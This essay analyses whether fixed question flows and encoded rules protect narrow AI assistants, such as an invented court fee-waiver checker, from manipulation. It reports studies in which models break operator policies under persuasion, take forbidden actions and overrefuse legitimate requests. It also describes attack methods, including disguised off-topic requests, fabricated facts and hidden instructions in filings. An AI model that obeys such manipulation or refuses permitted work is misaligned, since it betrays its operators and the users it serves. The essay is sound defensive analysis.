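# Can fixed questions and formally encoded rules make narrow AI assistants resistant to manipulation?

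## The design, the attacks it faces and the argument for it

A narrow assistant is a chatbot, built on a language model, that an organisation deploys for one bounded task, such as checking whether a person qualifies for a benefit. People can describe their situation in their own words instead of working out which box on a form applies to them, but some can use that freedom to talk the assistant into doing things its operator never intended. One proposed remedy limits the language model to asking set questions and leaves the decision to a separate program, which applies the law once someone has written it as formal rules. Whether this design resists manipulation is an open question. Manipulation here means input that a person chooses in order to make an assistant do what its operator's rules forbid.

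*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes narrow assistants from general ones by their tasks and tools. An airline's support assistant can look up a ticket or issue a refund, but it cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. A general-purpose assistant may control a whole computer. A narrow assistant's limits come from how it is deployed. The underlying model is usually a general one that can also write essays and software, so keeping it to one job takes work.

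### Why a user can talk a language model out of its instructions

A language model takes a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An operator turns it into a narrow assistant mainly by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the software places ahead of whatever the user types. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) puts the arrangement in one expression. If *F* is the model, *p* the operator's prompt and *d* the user's data, the model computes

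$$F(p \,\|\, d)$$

where the double bar means only that one string follows the other. Nothing in that operation marks where the operator's authority stops.

Older software had a similar problem. When a website builds a database query by pasting in a visitor's search term, it can end up running a command typed into the search box. This attack is called SQL injection, after the query language. Programmers fixed it with parameterised queries, which set the query's structure before the visitor's text arrives, so the database treats the text as a value whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this fix works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. In *Prompt injection is not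 SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that inside the model there is no "data" and no "instruction", only the next token. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can steer into using its own powers on the outsider's behalf.

Developers label text with tags that mark it as coming from the operator, the user or a tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how those tags affect a model's internal state. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to read from that state which source the model was treating the text as coming from. When they ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening, style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning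 at 85 per cent with the correct tags, 83 per cent with no tags, and 85 per cent when the researchers tagged the whole conversation as user text. The measured confusion about the text's source also predicted real failures. Across 1,000 attempts to make an assistant leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content or take actions that its developer trained it to refuse or its operator told it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone puts in a message or document so that the model obeys them instead of its operator. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines jailbreaks by their purpose, getting round restrictions on output, and prompt injection by its mechanism, combining untrusted input with a trusted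 party's prompt, so one message can be both. NIST calls a prompt injection indirect when the instructions arrive in material the model reads, such as a web page, rather than from the user.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible for any model that maps instructions and data into the same internal space with no enforced separation between them. Better training therefore cannot guarantee that such a model will resist every attack, but attacks on the best models now rarely succeed. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the forbidden result. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's automated attacks succeeded 0.01 per cent of the time when they came from the user and 0.21 per cent when they sat in third-party content.

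Such figures depend heavily on the number of tries. Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran its own curated attacks on the same model, and the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario was 8.5 per cent, down from 27.0 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those were different attacks, so repetition explains only part of the gap, but it matters a good deal by itself. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

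$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

and with *p* at 0.21 per cent and *k* at 1,000 that comes to about 88 per cent. A public service that anyone can open in a browser should expect many tries.

### A fee waiver as a test case

Suppose a court charges a fee for filing a claim and waives it for some people who cannot pay. (The court and its rule are invented.) The applicant must be resident. In addition, either monthly income must be below 1,500 and savings below 3,000, or the applicant must face "exceptional hardship". Write *W* for the waiver, *R* for residence, *I* for monthly income, *S* for savings and *H* for exceptional hardship:

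$$W \leftrightarrow R \land \big((I < 1500 \land S < 3000) \lor H\big)$$

The arrow means "exactly when", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

Mara is resident, so *R* is true. She earns 1,400 a month, which is under the income limit, but her 3,200 in savings is over the savings limit, so the inner bracket is false. The result therefore depends on *H*. Mara has just started paying for her father's nursing care, and the court will waive the fee only if those bills count as exceptional hardship.

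A rules engine is a program that applies encoded rules to stated facts and always gives the same outcome for the same facts. It can decide every part of Mara's case except *H*, because "exceptional hardship" has open texture, meaning the rule does not settle in advance which cases the phrase covers. Once somebody has answered yes or no to *H*, the engine can work out the rest. The formula has four yes-or-no conditions, which make 16 combinations, 5 of which end in a waiver. A tester can check all 16 in an afternoon, but nobody can check every sentence an applicant might type.

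### Four ways to build the assistant

The simplest design is free chat. The operator writes the fee-waiver rule into the system prompt, and the model chooses what to ask, interprets the answers and announces the result. The rule then has the same standing as any other text the model reads. Hong and colleagues ran benchmarks in which some requirements appeared only in the prompt, although ordinary code could have enforced them. Assistants broke these requirements in 20 to 78 per cent of tasks. Even without an attacker, one of the simulated airline assistants can get the rule wrong and cancel a flight that the customer has already taken.

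The design at the other extreme is a fixed form with no model. Mara fills in a few fields and a program evaluates the formula. Prompt injection is impossible because there is no model to inject a prompt into, but she also gets no help. She has to work out alone whether "income" means before or after tax and whether nursing bills amount to exceptional hardship. The form is the baseline for the other designs, because any weaknesses they add to it are the tradeoff for offering a conversation.

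The design keeps the form's logic and puts a model between it and the user. A program fixes the questions, their order and the type of answer each one takes, which is called structured elicitation. The model puts each question in plain words, explains terms, and turns the reply into a value the program can use, so that "about fourteen hundred" becomes 1,400. Grounding means deciding from a user's words or documents whether a fact used by the rules is true. It is the only step at which the model still handles free text. The rules engine then derives the outcome.

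A fourth design lets the model converse and plan freely but makes it act through tools, such as those for looking up a court record, registering a waiver or sending a letter. Before each action, a symbolic guardrail, which is a check in ordinary code or logic, allows or blocks it. A rules engine produces the decision itself, while a guardrail only vetoes actions the model has proposed. If the check on "register a waiver" evaluates the whole formula, the guardrail works almost like a rules engine for that decision, but the model can still converse freely.

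| Design | What chooses the next question | What turns the reply into facts | What settles the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chat, policy in the prompt | The model | The model | The model |
| Fixed form, no model | A program | The applicant, by filling in fields | A program |
| Model filling in answers for a rules engine | A program | The model | The rules engine |
| Model acting through guarded tools | The model | The model | The model proposes, code allows or blocks |

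### Four aims of manipulation

People who manipulate an assistant want different things, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

Off-purpose use means getting the assistant to do work outside its task, harmful or not. Mara might ask the court's assistant to write her son's history essay. The court would pay for the computing and might be embarrassed. Someone else could get help with fraud in the same way.

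Persuasion produces a wrong outcome when a user states the facts correctly but talks the assistant into misapplying the rule. For example, Mara might correctly state her savings as 3,200, then insist that this is close enough to the 3,000 limit, or that the court relaxed the limit last month. But if she truthfully describes her father's nursing bills, she is giving evidence, even if she also means to persuade, because the hardship clause invites such pleas.

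A user can get a wrong outcome without tricking the model by giving it false facts, as people did on paper forms. If Mara falsely says she has 2,900 in savings, the assistant works as its operator designed it to and grants her a waiver that the law denies her.

The remaining aim is to resist instructions hidden in documents, which courts have already encountered. In August 2026 a US judge revoked a litigant's right to file electronically because he had hidden text in a filing against the New York Bariatric Group telling any AI system that read it to side with him. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) describes the case as apparently the first documented attack of its kind on a US court. Lawyers in Brazil were fined about $16,000 for a similar attempt after the court's own AI flagged the hidden text, according to Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian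 lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*.

Both courts caught the attempt, but we can infer little from that about how many go unnoticed. A year before the US case, Scott Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned in a passage on Techdirt's *prompt injection* page that a summarising tool reads the full text layer of a file, including words that no human reader would see. Lawyers who tested this found that some models detected such text and others did not. For the fee waiver, the obvious place to hide such text is an uploaded bank statement.

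NIST would class both persuasion and hidden instructions as "integrity violation", which means forcing a system to work against its intended objectives. Separating them is useful here because they enter the system at different points. The aims can also combine. For example, if the model followed a hidden instruction to record savings of 2,900, the engine would receive a false fact that Mara never stated.

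### The argument in six premises

The case for set questions and encoded law runs as follows.

1. The operator can bound the task, listing in advance everything the assistant has to do.
2. Set questions limit what a user's input can do.
3. Persuasion has no effect on the rules engine.
4. The encoded rules are faithful to the law.
5. The facts that reach the engine are true.
6. Nothing harmful passes by another route.

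Therefore no input can make the assistant do what its operator's rules forbid.

An attacker can manipulate the assistant either by corrupting its decision or by getting it to do something other than decide. Premises 3, 4 and 5 cover the first kind of manipulation with the claim that the right rules, applied mechanically to true facts, give the right outcome. Premises 1, 2 and 6 cover the second kind.

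The bounded task (premise 1) is the defense against off-purpose use. A fee waiver needs four facts and a letter. If the operator builds steps only for those, the program has no step for writing a history essay when a user requests one.

Set questions (premise 2) also address off-purpose use, and they are the design's defence against hidden instructions. When the program asks about savings, it accepts only a number, so a page of argument is either reduced to a number or rejected. This resembles a parameterised query, whose structure is fixed before the input arrives. The resemblance is weaker when a model extracts the answer. If Mara types 3200 into a field, ordinary code handles it, but if a model reads her bank statement to find the figure, it also reads everything else in the file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that even valid input may carry instructions in its content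 or formatting, so checking the form of an answer does not by itself separate data from instructions. An applicant's description of her hardship, for example, is valid input that could carry instructions. Marking it as "data" helps somewhat, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) denies that delimiters and role labels create a hard security boundary.

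Premise 3, that argument cannot change the engine's output, addresses attacks by persuasion. The engine contains no language model, so it will compute that 3,200 is not less than 3,000 whatever Mara argues. David C recommends this general type of protection, deterministic safeguards outside the model that constrain what the system can do, over trying to keep malicious text away from it. An attacker must then use persuasion to influence the facts instead, and *H* is the easiest of them to influence.

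Faithful encoding (premise 4) answers none of the four aims on its own. The argument needs it because an engine with the wrong rule applies the wrong rule every time. Suppose a programmer misplaces one pair of brackets:

$$W \leftrightarrow (R \land I < 1500 \land S < 3000) \lor H$$

Now 9 of the 16 combinations lead to a waiver instead of 5, and the four extra ones all describe non-residents in hardship. An applicant who discovers this can get a waiver the law does not allow while answering every question truthfully.

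Premise 5, that the facts are true, addresses attempts to win with false ones. The design assumes this premise more than it defends it, because neither the questions nor the engine can tell whether the true figure is 2,900 or 3,200. The premise requires two things. The applicant must be honest, or the court must have a record to check her answers against. The model must also record what she actually said, and an attacker who aims a hidden instruction at the grounding step is trying to prevent this.

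The absence of other routes (premise 6) addresses off-purpose use and hidden instructions when they work through features surrounding the decision. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, recounts how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends on customer-service chatbots and earned over 50,000 dollars in rewards for the flaws he reported. Many such bots will email a customer a transcript of the chat, and De Ceukelaire found that some could be used to send a fraudulent message to someone else from the company's own trusted address. A fee-waiver assistant with a flawless engine could still have the same transcript feature. David C passes on a rule of thumb for such cases, from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's.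 In the court's case, a model that has just read Mara's bank statement should not be able to do anything Mara could not do herself.

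## Assistants kept to one task by instructions alone

The easiest way to keep an assistant to one task is to instruct it to do only that. In the free-chat design, only the system prompt does this. If such instructions worked reliably, the court would not need fixed questions or a rules engine. The instructions would have to stop the model both from writing an essay for Mara's son and from granting her a waiver because she argued well. Researchers have mostly tested these two kinds of resistance separately.

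### Refusing work outside the task

Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote 21 system prompts for *OffTopicEval*, each of which turns a general model into a single-purpose assistant, such as a bank's help desk or a scheduler for medical appointments. The prompts set out the role, the permitted and forbidden requests, rules for resisting prompt injection, a stock reply for anything out of scope, and examples of good refusals.

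The researchers tested the prompts on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For off-topic requests, they used 3,351 exam questions in subjects from anatomy to international law. They then had another model rewrite each question to look like the assistant's ordinary business but keep the same answer, so a physics problem might reach the bank's assistant as a customer's query. In their checks, nearly 99 per cent of the rewrites kept the original content.

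On the English questions, the 12 models in the main comparison failed to refuse an average of 30.3 per cent of the plain requests and 74.2 per cent of the disguised ones. The paper's introduction gives averages of 12.24 and 70.72 per cent, but these do not match its results table. In the table, three large models failed to refuse an average of 12.24 per cent of the plain requests and 82.96 per cent of the disguised ones, a rise of 70.72 percentage points.

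An assistant that refused everything would never go off topic, so the benchmark's score also counts legitimate requests. If *a* is the percentage of on-topic requests that the model accepts, and *r* is the average of its refusal rates for plain and disguised off-topic requests, the score is their harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2ar}{a + r}$$

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The largest Qwen-3 model, with 235 billion parameters, accepted 99.05 per cent of on-topic requests. It refused 99.32 per cent of plain off-topic requests but only 28.70 per cent of disguised ones, so *r* is 64.01 and the score is

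$$\frac{2 \times 99.05 \times 64.01}{99.05 + 64.01} = 77.77$$

That was the second-best score in the main comparison, even though the model complied with 71 per cent of the disguised requests. Averaging the two refusal rates hides this weakness, which an attacker would use.

The best closed models, which their developers offer only as a service, did far better.

| Closed model | Score | On-topic accepted (%) | Plain off-topic refused (%) | Disguised off-topic refused (%) |
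|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.45 | 99.81 | 95.14 | 95.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.09 | 94.76 | 99.90 | 99.19 |
| GPT-5 | 89.04 | 99.05 | 98.38 | 63.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 79.90 | 96.67 | 98.86 | 37.32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.07 | 64.76 | 97.62 | 92.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60.05 | 99.90 | 7.90 | 77.96 |

Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to solving this test in 2025, and there appear to be no published scores for their successors. The small models are erratic, and a public body running a free service may well pick one because it is cheap. GPT-4o mini turned away more than a third of the legitimate questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered nearly all the plain off-topic ones. A high score also shows resistance only to this one style of disguise. When Lei and colleagues reworked an off-topic coding request further, ChatGPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered it.

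Longer instructions help, mostly against people who don't disguise their off-topic requests. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 refused 29.76 per cent of plain off-topic requests when given only the first paragraph of its system prompt, and 82.29 per cent when given all eight. For disguised requests, the same change raised its refusal rate from 2.50 to 23.52 per cent.

The researchers also tried adding a reminder after the user's message, so that the operator's instructions come last. One version tells the model to set the message aside and go back to its system prompt. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's refusals of disguised requests from 4.21 to 85.43 per cent and barely affected legitimate users. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same reminder raised refusals of disguised requests to 93.81 per cent but also made the model reject 43 per cent of legitimate ones, so its overall score fell. Another version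 has the model restate the request in its shortest form before answering. It raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised requests from 63.35 to 74.52 per cent, and the model still accepted 98.40 per cent of legitimate ones. Operators who want to use such a reminder have to test it on the exact model they run, and again whenever that model changes.

Answering one disguised question can make an assistant less likely to refuse others. Llama-3.3 70B, acting as a human-resources assistant, refused 68.92 per cent of disguised questions at first, but only 2.79 per cent after it had answered one.

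Lei and colleagues go too far in treating an answer to a harmless off-topic question as a sign that the operator has lost control of the assistant. A model that solves a physics problem for a bank customer may still refuse to move money, and the assistants they tested had no such decisions to make. Their results are good evidence about off-purpose use, but it would take a different experiment to show whether an assistant will follow a rule when someone wants it broken.

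### Holding to a policy under pressure

Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment at IBM, described in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*. They built a benchmark called τ-break from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an assistant with a written policy talks to a simulated customer and acts on a database through tools. For the airline part, they ran an assistant with no policy on 50 tasks and looked for actions that the real policy forbids, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. This gave them 20 scenarios in which the customer wants something forbidden. For the retail part, they added a rule that the assistant must authenticate customers before any sensitive action, and built 30 scenarios around it.

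The attacker, CRAFT, is a team of four language models with access to the policy. One identifies the rules that block the customer's request, another plans a story to get round them, a third lists facts the customer should not mention, and the fourth talks to the assistant for up to 30 turns. With GPT-4o as both attacker and assistant, CRAFT obtained the forbidden action in 70.0 per cent of airline attempts. A well-known generic jailbreak succeeded in 35.0 per cent, less often than a simulated customer who simply asked for the forbidden action, who succeeded in 42.5 per cent. An operator who tested this assistant only with well-known jailbreaks would therefore have greatly overestimated its resistance to manipulation.

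CRAFT did better because it had the full policy and made up facts to fit it. Its success rate fell to 55.0 per cent without the model that analyses the policy, and to 46.6 per cent without the model that plans the story. Some of these failures therefore come from accepting false claims, for example that the customer had bought insurance, and not from giving in to argument. Giving the attacker the full policy is realistic for a court, since the rules on fee waivers are public, but may be less so for a company whose rules are internal.

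Even the very simple retail rule was broken by GPT-4o in 2.5 per cent of attempts and by Qwen2.5 70B in 31.7 per cent. The researchers also tried defences that added more text. Marking the policy as more important than anything the user wrote helped little. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before every reply worked best, but CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80 per cent of scenarios when given four attempts at each.

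All five models in these tests date from 2024, so the rates may not describe current assistants. Airline support may also be easier to exploit than other customer service. In *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, Zhang (2025) sent 100 scripted attempts to win unauthorised concessions to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, across ten kinds of customer service. Airline support was the easiest to exploit, but Zhang scored only the first reply and so did not measure the effect of persistence.

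### What the policy text and a trained guard achieve

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model on rules like those of an administrative office: limits on amounts, hours when an operation is forbidden, records that only their owner may see, and actions that need two approvals. The tests used simulated environments with working tools and databases. In every violating case, the assistant was allowed to use the tool but used it in a way that broke a rule, such as transferring more than the limit.

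They compared Claude Sonnet 5 with and without the policy in its prompt. They also trained a neural guardrail, a model that judges whether an input, output or action is allowed. Their guardrail reads the request, the policy, the visible state of the database and the assistant's proposed action, and can block that action. They trained it over ten rounds. In each round, an attacking model wrote new requests, and the guardrail learned from a fresh set of permitted and forbidden actions, including some it had misjudged.

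| Arrangement | Forbidden actions, familiar scenarios (%) | Forbidden actions, new scenarios (%) | Legitimate requests rejected, familiar (%) | Legitimate requests rejected, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No policy in the prompt | 98.50 | 99.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Policy in the prompt | 14.77 | 13.16 | 8.79 | 9.21 |
| Trained guard, no policy in the prompt | 8.22 | 7.89 | 7.48 | 5.92 |

The researchers built the test cases from actions that an assistant without the policy had already taken, so the starting figure of 98 per cent was nearly guaranteed. The failure rate with the policy is therefore more informative than the size of the drop. With the rule in its instructions, a recent model still broke it in about 14 per cent of threat episodes and turned away about one honest request in eleven.

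The guard cut violations by 40 to 44 per cent and rejected fewer honest requests. Since it screened the actions of an assistant that had not seen the policy, the result does not show what the two protections would achieve together. In the same test, PolicyGuard-4B, a small guard model that other researchers had trained for this kind of work, rejected under 3 per cent of honest requests but let through violations in 28 to 33 per cent of threat episodes. GPT-6-luna, used as a guard with no special training, let through violations in 14 to 17 per cent of threat episodes and rejected 15 to 19 per cent of honest requests.

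The more actions an assistant takes in a job, the more chances there are for a false alarm, and a single one is enough to stop the job. Shang and colleagues also ran their guard on records of longer jobs, about 15 actions each, from a separate benchmark. It wrongly blocked something in two thirds of the legitimate jobs, though there were only 18 of these, so the figure is rough. A fee-waiver assistant takes few actions, so false alarms would stop fewer of its jobs.

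Many of these rules do not need a trained judge. The researchers labeled their data with ordinary code that checks each rule, and they note that operators can use these checks directly where they are complete. The guard is for policies that nobody has turned into code. In Mara's case, only the hardship clause would need a guard.

### How far better models have closed the gap

An operator could reasonably argue that all these failures are temporary. There is good evidence for this on off-topic requests, where Llama-3.3 70B let through 96 per cent of the disguised ones and Gemini 2.5 Pro less than 1 per cent. There is also some evidence on policies. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked agents in 14 simulated domains, including customer service. In customer service, when the user was the attacker, attacks succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time against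 Claude Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, and 70.2 per cent of the time against GPT-5.2 running on OpenAI's agent kit. The two were similarly good at legitimate tasks, so competence alone does not make an agent resistant. The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI, because the researchers had developed their attacks against GPT-5.1, which is closely related to GPT-5.2.

The newest and most troubling evidence comes from *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which gave a retailer's assistant a policy that explicitly forbids what the attacker is trying to get. The attacker is a language model with no access to the policy. It has a plausible story and a list of persuasion tactics, and it adapts to each refusal. Claude Opus 4.8 failed in 28.19 per cent of these conversations, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 33.56 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35.95 per cent. Three other models,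 all open-weight, failed in 42 to 48 per cent.

When the customer first completed an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation, the rates for the three leading models rose to between 42 and 51 per cent. Sending the whole policy again just before the attack made no difference, which suggests that the rise did not happen because the policy was too far back in the conversation. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash together failed 50.4 per cent of the time without the reminder and 51.3 per cent with it. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also tested two published guards, a set of coded checks and a language model that reads the dialogue. With either guard, the average failure rate was still about 30 per cent.

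These rates need some discounting. They are higher than pure attack success rates would be, because they also count conversations in which the assistant refused the forbidden request but then failed to carry out a permitted alternative. The retailer's assistant has 33 tools, far more than a fee waiver needs, and an assistant with one job gives a customer less opportunity to build trust through a different request. The models are also no longer the newest, and GPT-6 Astra resisted Gray Swan's attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

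GPT-4o's 70 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8's 28 per cent can't be read as a trend, because the tasks, the attackers and the definitions of failure all differ, and the attacks have improved along with the models. A current model would probably do very well on the original 20 airline scenarios, but models from this year still broke written rules often enough to matter when attackers adapted.

### What a small failure rate means when an attacker can try again

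The table uses the earlier formula for repeated, independent attempts. Its inputs are rates from the experiments above and GPT-6 Astra's rate of 0.01 per cent under OpenAI's automated user attacks.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.77% (Claude Sonnet 5 with the policy) | 79.8% | over 99.9% | 5 |
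| 8.22% (trained guard) | 57.6% | 98.6% | 9 |
| 1.3% (Claude Opus 4.6 in customer service) | 12.3% | 48.0% | 53 |
| 0.01% (GPT-6 Astra) | 0.1% | 0.5% | about 6,900 |

Halving a small success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts an attacker needs. A determined applicant needs four more tries to get past the trained guard than to get past the policy prompt. At a rate of 0.01 per cent, an attacker would need thousands of attempts. Few people would rephrase a plea to a court that many times, although someone with a script might.

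Real attempts are not independent, however. Against GPT-4o in the airline scenarios, CRAFT succeeded in 70.0 per cent of cases with one attempt, 79.2 with two, 83.8 with three and 85.0 with four. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 99.2 per cent by the fourth. CRAFT probably succeeded almost every time in some scenarios and hardly ever in others, so trying again added little in either. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found a similar clustering. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed one of their 17 families of scenarios, which combines a change of recovery email with a password reset, in every conversation that the researchers could score.

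So the table probably overstates how much repeated attempts help someone with a single fixed goal. But the average rate understates the danger from someone who can choose among goals, or who hears from other users which story works, because that person may need only one attempt. A court could limit attempts per case, which an anonymous eligibility checker could not easily do. The limit would help against applicants who keep rephrasing until they get lucky, but not against one who arrives with a story already known to work.

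## Fixed question flows and what they take away from an attacker

Most of the fee-waiver rule needs only yes-or-no answers and numbers. If the program accepts nothing else, an applicant can't sway it with arguments or a practised story, except in the hardship question.

### How a question flow works

A question flow is the program that carries out structured elicitation. It holds the set questions and the rules for moving between them. GOV.UK, the British government's website, publishes question flows called "smart answers". Its developer documentation, *Application: smart-answers*, describes them as a way to present complex information as a series of questions leading to an outcome. *Document type: smart_answer* lists 30 of them, including checkers for visas, benefits and the state pension age.

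In the court's flow, the residence question takes yes or no, and the income and savings questions take a number that is zero or more. The program stores the answers and uses them to pick the next question. If Mara types a paragraph into the savings field, the program shows the question again. It doesn't need to determine whether the paragraph is an attack, a plea or an honest mistake. The trained guards that Shang and colleagues tested had to make that kind of judgement about every action, and some of their judgements were wrong.

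Checking the type of an answer still takes some care. In Germany, "1.400" means fourteen hundred, but a program that expects English number formats may read it as 1.4, which is below the income limit.

A designer can draw the whole question flow in advance as a tree, or use backward chaining, in which the program starts from the conclusion it has to reach and asks only for the facts it still needs. *Interview logic*, from the manual for docassemble, a free tool for building guided legal interviews, gives the example of a benefit for anyone who is disabled or at least 60. To decide whether someone is eligible, the program finds the rule that defines eligibility and first asks for the person's age. If the person is 60 or older, it doesn't ask about disability, because the answer could not change the result.

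If the program works through the fee-waiver formula in its original order (residence, income, savings, hardship), backward chaining produces six possible interviews.

| Answers, in the order the program asks | Outcome | Combinations covered |
|---|---|---|
| Not resident | Refused | 8 |
| Resident, income low enough, savings low enough | Waived | 2 |
| Resident, income low enough, savings too high, hardship | Waived | 1 |
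| Resident, income low enough, savings too high, no hardship | Refused | 1 |
| Resident, income too high, hardship | Waived | 2 |
| Resident, income too high, no hardship | Refused | 2 |

The six interviews cover all 16 combinations, including the 5 that end in a waiver. The program asks Mara about hardship, but someone with the same income and 2,900 in savings would never reach that question.

The order of the questions affects how many people can enter free text. Unless the author sets an order, docassemble asks for each fact when it reaches it in the rule. If a programmer put the hardship condition before the income test, every resident would answer the hardship question, including those who qualify without it. The outcomes would be the same, but more people would write free text. The court should therefore leave hardship until last, although applicants who fail the income or savings test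 would still write free text, and they have the most reason to argue.

docassemble also applies its rules again each time a screen loads. The manual imagines somebody who starts preparing a complaint the day before the legal deadline and finishes a week after it. A program that remembered only the person's place in the interview would let them carry on, because they had already passed the deadline check. One that rechecks the rules against the current facts stops them. For the same reason, an applicant cannot pass the savings test, go back to change the figure, and keep the earlier result.

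### Testing every path, and then adding a text box

A tester who runs the 16 combinations also has to try figures on either side of each limit, such as 1,499.99 and 1,500, but not every amount, because the program treats all valid figures on the same side alike. Twenty yes-or-no questions would make 1,048,576 combinations. A computer can still run them all, but a person has to decide which outcomes are right.

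Developers can test a fixed question flow completely, but they may not do so. GOV.UK's developers noted in a decision record, *smart-answers* (2021), that they had three approaches to testing flows and applied none of them consistently.

Now suppose the court adds one box in which applicants describe their hardship, and a model reads the description and returns yes or no for *H*. The questions, their order and the possible outcomes stay the same, and a tester can still check what the program does with a yes and with a no. But she cannot check in advance whether the model will always return the right answer.

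The rest of the formula limits the damage. Residence, income and savings can combine in 8 ways. In 4 of these the applicant is not resident, so the court refuses the waiver whatever the box contains. In 1 the applicant qualifies without hardship. The box affects the outcome only in the other 3, where an attacker who could make the model answer yes every time would get a waiver. In the free-chat design, an attacker with the same control over the model could get one in all 7 combinations that do not already guarantee it.

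This count assumes that the text goes nowhere else. If a second model later summarises the description for a clerk or quotes it in a letter, any instructions hidden in it could influence that model as well. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discuss a similar problem with an imagined medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a database or a doctor, and explains it to the patient. Deleting the patient's message before the model writes its explanation helps, but the summary could still contain injected instructions. They suggest forcing the summary into a fixed structure with no open-ended text, which they say leaves no room for an injection.

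That is right about instructions, but the structure can still hold false values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also discuss a tool that screens job applications, and they accept that a prompt injection in a CV could make a model overstate the candidate's years of experience. Their case studies are arguments about designs, and they ran no attacks to test them.

### Four jobs for the model

How much an attacker can gain depends on the job that the model does within the flow.

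| Model's job | Off-purpose use | Persuasion | False facts from the user | Instructions hidden in documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rewording set questions | Only if it reads the user's messages | Can distort an explanation but not the rules | Yes | Only if it reads documents |
| Extracting answers from free text | Very little, if only typed values leave the model | Yes, mainly over hardship | Yes | Yes, for any fact it takes from a document |
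| Choosing the next question | Yes, if it writes its own questions | Yes, if it also decides when it has heard enough | Yes | Yes, if it reads documents |

With no model, the attacker can only lie, or try to persuade whichever human reads the hardship box.

Rewording is nearly as safe if the model receives only the official question and a setting such as "plain Spanish". The court can then generate the wordings in advance and have someone check them. Once Mara can ask whether "income" means before or after tax, the model reads her words and writes back freely, so she can also ask it to write her son's history essay. Her answers still go to the program through buttons and number fields, so she cannot get a waiver by persuading the model. She might, however, learn from a helpful explanation which answer would get her one. Lauritsen and Westermann (2026), in *In With the Old*, expect some lawyers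 to attack conversational help with court forms as "coaching the witness".

A model can also reword the result. *Chain of Prompts and Memories for Accessible Symbolic Applications* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to explain the output of CrossJustice, an expert system on the rights of criminal suspects in the European Union, and the code of a loan contract. The model did not ask users fixed questions. The evaluation covered only these two cases, which legal and technical experts judged by eye, and it involved no lay users or attackers. Early explanations left out facts, such as that a translation could be oral, and made the meaning of "essential" document too broad or too narrow.

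The final CrossJustice explanation mentioned a right to complain about the quality of a translation. The directive grants this right, but the expert system's output did not include it. Billi and colleagues count this correct addition in the model's favour, but it also shows that a model explaining a decision can state things the rules engine never derived. If an applicant could influence the explanation, she might receive an official-looking message saying her waiver was granted when the court had recorded a refusal. Deleting the applicant's messages before the model writes the explanation would remove the most direct way to influence it.

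When the model extracts answers, an attacker can no longer make it write an essay but can still try to make it extract a wrong value. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025) acknowledge in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* that uncertainty in what a model extracts carries through to the result even when an exact solver applies the rule. The program can show Mara the value it is about to use and ask her to confirm it. This would catch an honest misreading of "about fourteen hundred" or an instruction that someone else had planted to harm her, but not an instruction she had planted herself, because she would willingly confirm savings of 2,900.

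If the model picks each question from a fixed list, and the program makes no decision until it has every fact the rule needs, an attacker who manipulates the model's choice can only waste time. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this kind of arrangement an action selector, because the model only matches a request to one of several prepared actions. Manipulation becomes dangerous when the model writes the questions itself and also decides when to stop asking.

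### What tests of real systems found

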